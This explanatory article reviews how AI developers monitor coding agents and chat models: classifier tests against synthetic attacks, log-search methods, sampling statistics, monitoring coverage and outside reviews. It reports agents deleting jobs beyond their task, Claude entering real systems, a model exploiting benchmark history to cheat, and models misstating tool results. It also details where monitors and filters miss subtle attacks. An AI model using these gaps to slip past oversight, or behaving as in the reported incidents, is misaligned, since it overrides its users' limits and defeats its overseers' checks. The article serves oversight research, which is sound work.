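Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo then shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether its code is public.

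Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic did not publish separate miss rates for the unseen attacks. If the classifier originally missed 12% of these too, the new rate would be about 6% + (0.02 × 88%) = 7.8%. This is close to the combined figure, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on having seen the attacks. But all the attacks came from Apollo and may resemble one another. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate, so the classifier may also have become stricter with harmless actions.

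In another study, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Based on Anthropic's breakdown, 110 commands got past both the testers and the classifier. Willison considers auto mode better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still run.

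The classifier's effect on prompt injections is hard to measure because Anthropic's latest models seldom obeyed the test attacks anyway. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without the safeguards, an average of 0.09% succeeded.

Counts from real use can be ambiguous too. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and 26 independent checks per session, about 10% of harmless sessions would include at least one block.

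### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested. However, Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions. The difference would be unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 sessions in each group (63 harmful sessions against 24), but could easily do so with 100 in each (about six against two).

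The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose developers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode. The published rates would then give 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse overall. The systems could flag more sessions in auto mode because it lets agents work for longer, which gives the systems more actions to flag. Neither group includes harmful sessions that the systems didn't flag.

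Anthropic also limited the sample to accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis, which excluded business customers who had not opted in. Businesses are probably more likely to let agents work on live databases, so the study may include few of the users whom an agent could harm most.

The comparison may reflect differences between customers as well as between modes. Auto mode became available on the Pro plan in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *What's new*, so earlier sessions on that plan could appear only in the manual group.

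Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), dates the general release to 10 July, so auto mode was still an optional preview during the study. At launch, Anthropic recommended it for isolated environments, and the company's engineers advised against using it in place of careful review of high-stakes systems. Developers who followed this advice would have approved actions manually in their riskiest work.

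This alone could produce the published gap. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode the developer uses.

| | On live systems | Other work | Serious harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 59% of sessions | 41% of sessions | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 16% of sessions | 84% of sessions | 2.4% |

The classifier has no effect in this example. A real benefit could also look smaller than it is if careful developers kept approving actions themselves and careless ones switched to auto mode.

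Some of the harm in the manual approval group may come from commands that nobody read, because by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval request. The grades are another weak point, because Anthropic reported no check of the model's accuracy. In the study of 20,574 public coding sessions, the model and the experts agreed least on severity.

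A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. Anthropic could have run such a comparison when it began making auto mode the default on several plans on 14 August, by first giving the new default to a random half of the eligible accounts. Users could still have switched modes, but a difference in harm between the two halves would have been much better evidence of the default's effect.

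## How OpenAI chose which past conversations to examine

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval covered only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. For a study published in early 2026, OpenAI instead used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened, and then to look for a cause in ChatGPT's replies (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). This method can reveal problems that nobody has thought to test for, but only if they affect how the user writes.

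### From a worsening mood to a diagnosis

OpenAI used conversations from people whose settings let it use their data to improve its models. One of its reasoning models, acting as a judge, looked for signs that the user was becoming more frustrated, upset or discouraged. It then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that could explain the change, and quoted its evidence. Models then grouped the diagnoses into common themes. The judge assessed the replies users had received, rather than a new model's replies to the same conversations.

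In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. Without that message, a judge would have had little reason to think the code was wrong.

In another, a user asked for help rewriting a message that requested a gift card, in an intimate context typical of romance scams. ChatGPT warned against asking for money but wrote a polished version anyway. The judge flagged the conversation because it classified the pleas in the message as signs of the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

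Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, and most violations could still be in other conversations. Suppose that mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. That would put 400 violations in the conversations where mood worsened and 1,800 in the others, so reviewers who read only the first group would miss 82% of the violations.

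OpenAI also compared three of its models as judges, using a mix of real conversations and ones in which testers had tried to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5's severity ratings were closest to those of human experts, followed by o3's and then o1's. The models ranked in the same order on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the stronger models did better mainly because they found more of the real problems. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this work. All three judges would have lower precision on real traffic, where problems are rarer than in the test set.

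### When the user has nothing to complain about

These were chat conversations, not agent sessions. In the invented session, the developer might well thank the agent, so the developer's messages would give a judge no sign of the theft. The study of public coding sessions could also miss misbehaviour that users' messages don't reveal. An agent that works overnight may receive no messages from its user.

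If the user is the attacker, their mood can be a misleading sign of whether the agent misbehaved. The spies who used Claude Code were probably annoyed when it refused a request and pleased when it complied.

User reports have similar gaps. Many people don't report the forbidden content they see, and some were looking for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports on the image-sharing platform Pinterest and the share of views that went to forbidden content.

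### Random samples, known patterns and unusual behaviour

A random sample shows how common a problem is and does not depend on anyone's reaction, but it takes a lot of reading. Liu explains in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) that YouTube needs about 100 examples of a violation to estimate its frequency to within 20%, and that random samples often contain no examples of the rarer kinds. At the earlier rate of 100 attacks per million sessions, reviewers would have to read about a million sessions to find 100 attacks.

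Searching for known attack patterns, such as a malicious address or a phrase from an earlier injection, takes much less compute, but it misses cases that are worded differently. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and other organisations wrote a guide to reading logs, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, they looked for agents that had refused a task by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed other clear ones that contained none of these words. The guide also recommends reading logs of different lengths, runs with tool errors, and successful runs that were suspiciously short.

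A third approach looks for unusual behaviour without defining it in advance. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) does this by comparing groups of agents. A model summarises each tool call, leaving out project-specific details, and software places similar summaries close together on a map. The map highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others, and a person reads a few actions from each area.

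They tried this on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that someone has removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands for reading the project's history, where it could still copy the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A judge might well have missed this, because when the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar command from another benchmark, it called the command routine until they told it about the exploit.

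On three sets of benchmark logs, reviewers using Hodoscope's order would have reached the first confirmed case of cheating after one to four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 under random sampling. However, the cheating was fairly common. On one benchmark, the suspicious commands made up 2% of the model's actions, which was enough to form a visible cluster. One theft in 10,000 sessions would be too rare to form one. The method also needs a sensible comparison, such as sessions from before and after a model update, because a type of attack that is equally common in both groups would not stand out.

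### Rules that choose actions for a judge

Fixed rules on tool calls can pick out risky actions wherever they occur. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) used two kinds of rule. A single-event rule matches one action, such as a particular type of shell command. A sequence rule matches an action that follows an earlier event in the log, such as an upload after the agent has read sensitive data. When a rule matches, a judge reads the action and the records that led up to it.

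The researchers started with a single rule that selected every action that could change something or send information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which served as the judge, then revised the rules and the judge's instructions over five rounds, using examples of harmful runs the system had missed and harmless runs it had flagged. The table shows results on 149 stored runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office tasks.

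| | Judge reads every action | Starting rule and instructions | Revised rules and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Judge calls per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than a judge that read everything, and it missed seven more of the 81 unsafe runs. Zhang, Yang and Xu examined ten runs that only the full reading had caught. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that mattered. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by the page element's number instead of its label, so the rules could not detect what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the judge was given the relevant action but was too lenient.

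The detection rates include cases where the judge refused to assess a log because of its harmful content, since the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Refusals account for 14 of the revised system's 59 detections. Without them, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

The system can check actions before they run, but it was tested on stored records, so the results are also relevant to searching old logs. The main difference is the share of unsafe runs, which was more than half in the test. If a million logged sessions included 100 attacks, the same error rates would produce about 73 true alarms and 59,000 false ones. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on four mistakes in 68 safe runs, and it was 24.2% on a separate validation set.

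### Estimating what nobody read

Reading only suspicious logs can't show how common a problem is overall. To estimate that, reviewers can use stratified sampling, which means dividing all the logs into groups, reading a random sample from each, and scaling up the results. In the following invented example, a detector has flagged 10,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, and reviewers read 3,000.

| | Sessions | Reviewed | Bad sessions found | Estimated total | 95% confidence interval |
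|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | about 370 to 650 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 | about 13 to 2,760 |

The two estimates are almost equal, but the second is far less certain. Each unflagged session that reviewers read stands for 495 unflagged sessions, so if they had missed the one bad session they found, the estimate would have dropped from 495 to zero. The detector's recall is just as uncertain. If there are 500 bad sessions among the flagged ones, recall could be anywhere from 15% to 97%.

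To estimate the total number of bad sessions, reviewers should read mostly unflagged sessions, although they often want to read mostly flagged ones because that is where they find attacks. Liu shows that each item's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the expected share of bad items in its group. The flagged sessions here are 100 times as likely to be bad, so each should be ten times as likely to be selected. Of 3,000 reviews, only about 275 would then go to flagged sessions and 2,725 to the rest.

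Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day. A model's risk score and the number of views determine each item's chance of selection, and the final estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. Reviewers find 6 to 11 times as many violations per item this way as when items are selected by views alone. The score affects only which items the reviewers (mostly language models) see, so a less accurate score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

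With such a system, the usual formulas give intervals that are too narrow if the low-risk groups happen to yield very few violations. Attackers may also learn to produce material that gets low scores. Liu therefore suggests mixing in some ordinary random sampling, typically between 10% and 50%, so that reviewers continue to see items to which the model gives low scores.

### When reviewers find nothing

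If the reviewers had found no bad sessions among the 2,000 unflagged ones, the estimate would have been zero, but the true number could still have been large. If a share *p* of sessions is bad, the chance of finding none in *n* random sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so finding none is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level.

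For 2,000 sessions, the limit is 0.15%, or 1,485 bad sessions among the 990,000. To show there are fewer than 100, reviewers would have to read about 29,700 unflagged sessions without finding a bad one. The rule also assumes they recognise every bad session they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

Zhang, Yang and Xu also tested their system on two simulated groups of agents and reported no false positives in 20 harmless runs. By the same rule, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 15%.

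### Correcting a flag rate for errors

It might seem possible to skip the reading altogether and work out the base rate from the share of sessions that a detector flags. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share flagged is

*q* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges, estimating *r* and *f* from human-labelled examples. The correction works well for common problems, but when a problem is rare, nearly all of *q* consists of false alarms, and a tiny error in *f* can exceed the base rate.

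In the first section's example, a million sessions included 100 attacks, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flagged 10,089 sessions. The formula gives the right answer only if the operator knows the false-positive rate almost exactly.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated attacks per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.80% | 2,340 |
| 0.98% | 325 |
| 1.00% | 100 |
| 1.02% | −125 |
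| 1.20% | −2,150 |

If an operator tested the detector on 10,000 harmless sessions and saw 100 false alarms, the false-alarm rate would probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%. That margin of 0.2 percentage points either way is 20 times the base rate of 0.01%. Reducing it to the size of the base rate would require about 3.8 million sessions known to be harmless.

This problem undermined a well-known study of Covid-19 antibodies in California in 2020. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 were positive. The researchers, who also adjusted for differences between their sample and the population, put the true infection rate at 2.5% to 4.2%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) pointed out in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* that the false-positive rate was based on only two errors in 401 samples known to be negative. After allowing for the uncertainty in that rate, they found that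 the infection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1.8%.

A larger test set would not help if it differed from the logs. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the error rates measured on the test set must also apply to the data being corrected. Biswas's tests showed that injection detectors often fail this condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is nearly as likely to flag a harmless item as a bad one, because *r* − *f* is then close to zero.

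The formula can't help if a detector never raises an alarm, because with *q* at zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative for any detector that is better than chance. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, and the judge's assessment didn't affect the result. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check had passed all 125.

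With stratified sampling, reviewers can measure a detector's precision without knowing its false-positive rate. If they read 1,000 flagged sessions and find 50 bad ones, the measured precision is 5%. They still have to read unflagged sessions to estimate how many attacks the detector missed.

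## How flagged logs reach human reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies with a lot of traffic can't have a person read every session a detector flags, although most of the earlier examples assumed this. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the monitor for its employees' coding agents raised about 10,000 flags a week, while a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. Whether anyone notices an attack therefore depends on the steps between the flag and the reader, and the companies have published little about how well those steps work.

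### From a finished session to a reviewer

Both companies use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and training new models. They worry that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could misuse its access to this work, for example by sabotaging research into its own risks.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic screen their agents' logs. After an agent has acted, a language model reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious. Automated filters may then discard some of the flags. People review the rest, decide whether the behaviour is concerning and choose a response.

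In Anthropic's February version, the judge was Claude Opus 4.5. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of the agents' code edits and shell commands. For each check, it also read everything the agent had done earlier in the session, so it covered more than 10% of actions. If it picked one command in ten at random, it would read an average of about 60% of the commands in a 20-command session.

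A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removed common types of false alarm, and a tool based on the same model summarised the remaining transcripts. The researcher read these summaries and the 20 full transcripts.

According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its own coding agents. After each session, the monitor read the agents' tool calls and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

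### What the published tests measure

In Anthropic's tests on synthetic attacks, its judge flagged 91% of 187 generated sessions with subtle attacks, and 98% to 100% of those in two smaller sets based on outside researchers' work. It also flagged all five real sessions that staff had edited by hand to include an attack. The edited sessions are the most realistic, but there are so few that a judge that caught only 70% of such attacks would still have a 17% chance of catching all five.

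GovAI's main objection is that flagging a transcript doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Anthropic acknowledges that it tested the judge but not the filter after it. The filter has to discard a large share of the flags to make the workload manageable, and it may discard real attacks along with the false alarms, as the second stage of Claude Code's action classifier did in tests.

OpenAI reported a different test, in which its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, blatantly in 30 and subtly in 70. If employees report ten of the blatant cases, and the monitor flags all 30 blatant cases but only seven of the subtle ones, it will have flagged every case that employees reported but missed 63 of the 100.

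### How four good percentages can miss half the attacks

The following example, with invented numbers, traces 1,000 attacks through the whole process.

| Step | Share that passes | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the session | 99% | 990 |
| The judge flags it | 90% | 891 |
| The later filters keep the flag | 70% | 624 |
| The reviewer recognises the attack | 80% | 499 |

The company detects about 50% of the attacks (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80), although it could truthfully publish the judge's detection rate of 90%. A perfect judge would raise the total to only 55%, while filters that never discarded a real attack would raise it to 71%.

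Each percentage has to apply to the attacks that remain after the previous step. If a company measures the steps separately and multiplies the results, it can get the wrong answer, because attacks that are hard for the judge to catch are probably hard for the filters and reviewers too.

| | Flagged | Kept by filters | Recognised | Detected, with 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant attacks | 100% | 95% | 98% | 92% |
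| Subtle attacks | 80% | 45% | 62% | 22% |
| Simple average | 90% | 70% | 80% | 57% |

The averages for the three middle columns haven't changed, but the company now detects 57% of attacks instead of 50%. The higher total makes it easy to overlook that the company misses nearly four out of five subtle attacks, which are probably the ones a capable and badly misaligned agent would attempt.

### GovAI's recommendations

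GovAI found no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about its offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either company's system was. It recommends that companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the automated steps send to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
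4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are worried about.

The first three recommendations would let outsiders do the calculation above with real numbers. To measure the third share properly, a company would have to mix synthetic transcripts into its reviewers' normal work, since people who know they are being tested tend to read more carefully. The usefulness of the second and third results depends on the fifth recommendation. If the synthetic attacks are unusually blatant, for example, the company will measure something close to the 92% in the table and learn little about the 22%.

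If companies publish such figures, future models might learn where monitoring is weak. Anthropic left some specific weaknesses out of its August 2026 report to keep them out of search engines and training data, but it published its overall coverage. A company could also show the more sensitive results to outside evaluators under a non-disclosure agreement.

### How much traffic the monitors cover

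Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, lists the coverage of the two monitors Anthropic had by then. One read only the model's output, including its reasoning, and checked all such output from the most common agent software. The other also read the prompt, which can show what the user asked for, and checked 25% of consequential tool calls in common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involved tools.

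The blog says the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic sampled each request independently at that rate, the monitor would have an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an agent that made 100. It would still have to recognise the problem from a small part of the session.

In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started helper agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the deletion. Anthropic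 said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most capable models.

OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In October, METR published a lower estimate, based on a pilot project that gave its researchers deep access to OpenAI's systems. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's internal agents ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable, only about 75% to 94% of their traffic qualified for monitoring. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since they come from different months and OpenAI's covers only coding. Coverage affects detection as much as any other step does. If the first step in the invented example passed on 75% to 94% of attacks instead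 of 99%, the company would detect 38% to 47% of them.

METR also found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

### Reviewers' workload and mistakes

By August, Anthropic's filters were passing about 50 transcripts a week to its researchers, up from about 20 in February. OpenAI's monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about 46 a week, all of which went to human reviewers, according to AI News. No alert reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor had screened tens of millions of sessions, so people reviewed at most about one in 20,000.

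A small team can read about 50 transcripts a week, so these numbers may reflect how much the companies can review rather than how often their agents misbehave. The numbers would also stay low if the filters discarded too many transcripts.

Neither company appears to have published how often its reviewers agree with each other about flagged sessions, or how often they dismiss a real problem. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or that rewarded cheating, and people decided which flags were correct. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. By spring 2026, problems were also appearing faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for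 about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The same thing could easily happen when people review agents' sessions, although that task differs from reviewing a training environment. When nearly all flags are false, reviewers get used to dismissing them. Anthropic's employees also approve their agents' commands carelessly, and the company suggests this is because hardly any of the commands are malicious.

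A session can be hard to judge even after a careful reading. The experts disagreed about severity in the public coding sessions, and if reviewers at Anthropic or OpenAI disagree as often, whether a case is escalated could depend on who reads it.

### From 18 minutes to seven months

OpenAI said in March that more serious cases reached a person within 30 minutes. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to one of the company's incident reports, about an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run was stopped 2.5 hours after that, so a faster monitor would have saved little time. Other incidents may have gone faster or slower.

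Problems that the usual monitoring misses can stay hidden for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude got into real organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

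Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review all of them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but finding the known cases again is a weak test for the same reason as OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be less good at finding a different kind of incident.

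Sometimes a flag never reaches a reviewer. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for contractors who rated or tested its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had the transcripts and later screened them with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Of the flagged transcripts, 62 were not deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

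### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. METR assessed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

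They were much less satisfied with the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version of the report includes examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

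Readers have to take this last point on trust because they can't check the withheld examples. It is more credible because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. METR made some minor changes in response to the company's feedback, but it redacted nothing and did not change its conclusions.

However, METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. An earlier exercise provides direct evidence: a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March testing the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The wider monitoring that Anthropic announced on 31 August may have fixed others, but the review doesn't assess it. METR expects different terms for its future reviews, after Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.

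### OpenAI's alerts for API customers

Businesses that build agents on OpenAI's models can also receive alerts, and they then do much of the review themselves. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, as documented in September 2026, describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions. When the agent does something consequential, such as sending sensitive data or deleting files, the monitor checks whether the agent is interpreting its instructions properly.

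The coverage depends on which of OpenAI's two main interfaces the customer uses, and on how the software keeps track of the conversation.

| How the customer's software calls the model | Monitored? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with saved reasoning, a continuous connection (WebSockets) or OpenAI's tool for shortening long conversations | Yes | Yes |
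| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | No, but it can send an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

To stop a conversation, OpenAI has to recognise the next request as part of it, which the features in the first row make possible. Without them, the monitor may detect a problem but can't identify which later requests to block, even if the customer has signed up for alerts.

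When OpenAI blocks a request, the customer's software receives an error. The software should then stop any further actions in that conversation, keep the relevant records and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so after a false alarm halfway through a long job, someone has to check what the agent has already changed before starting again.

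The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the block takes effect. If the developer in the invented session had used this system, the agent might have sent the shop's payment key to the outside address before it was blocked.

OpenAI's alert initially contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to retrieve the details. These include the type of problem, the identifiers of the request and the model's response, and whether OpenAI succeeded in registering a block. A registered block doesn't prove that the agent stopped. The details may also include a reason for the alert, but only as a general category, without a transcript or an account of what happened.

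The shop would therefore need its own log to find out which file the agent had sent, where it had sent it, and whether the developer had asked for the upload. It could use the identifiers to find the right session and compare the agent's actions with the request. It would have to do this for false alarms too, because OpenAI stresses that an alert means only that someone should review the agent's actions.

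Under zero data retention, the alert may omit even the general reason. If the shop had kept no logs either, it would know that something had seemed wrong with a particular request but would have no text to review. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not a complete history and that a customer may get a "not found" error when an alert's record is incomplete.

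## How OpenAI turns past conversations into tests and training changes

A provider can also use its logs to test the next model. In June 2026, OpenAI described deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that real users sent to an older one. The method aims to predict failures before release, whereas OpenAI's search for worsening moods found failures that had already reached users. It has predicted some large changes well, but it underestimated one problem by a factor of 21. OpenAI has also built tests from incidents involving its own agents and changed a model's training in response. It is hard to tell how much these changes help with problems other than the incidents that prompted them.

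### From an old message to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe a process that amounts to six steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations and keeps everything that came before each message.
2. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying details.
3. The new model writes its own reply to each message, in place of the older model's reply.
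4. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which OpenAI adds to its list of known ones.
5. A language model checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how common it will be after release.
6. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real replies and compares the results with the forecast.

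In the simulation for GPT-5.4, for example, about 92 of every 100,000 replies contained forbidden sexual content, compared with about 110 after release.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, chats with attached files, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about the agents that businesses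 run.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Knowing which problems will become more common is especially useful before a release. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the existing tests predicted seven (54%).

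Three of the existing tests' six errors concerned extremist content. No model failed those tests, so they predicted no change each time, while the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies. Leaving out extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the existing tests in seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If small changes are counted too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

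Predicting the actual rates was harder. The simplest forecast is that each problem will be as common with the new model as with the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The table shows some of its best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
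|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

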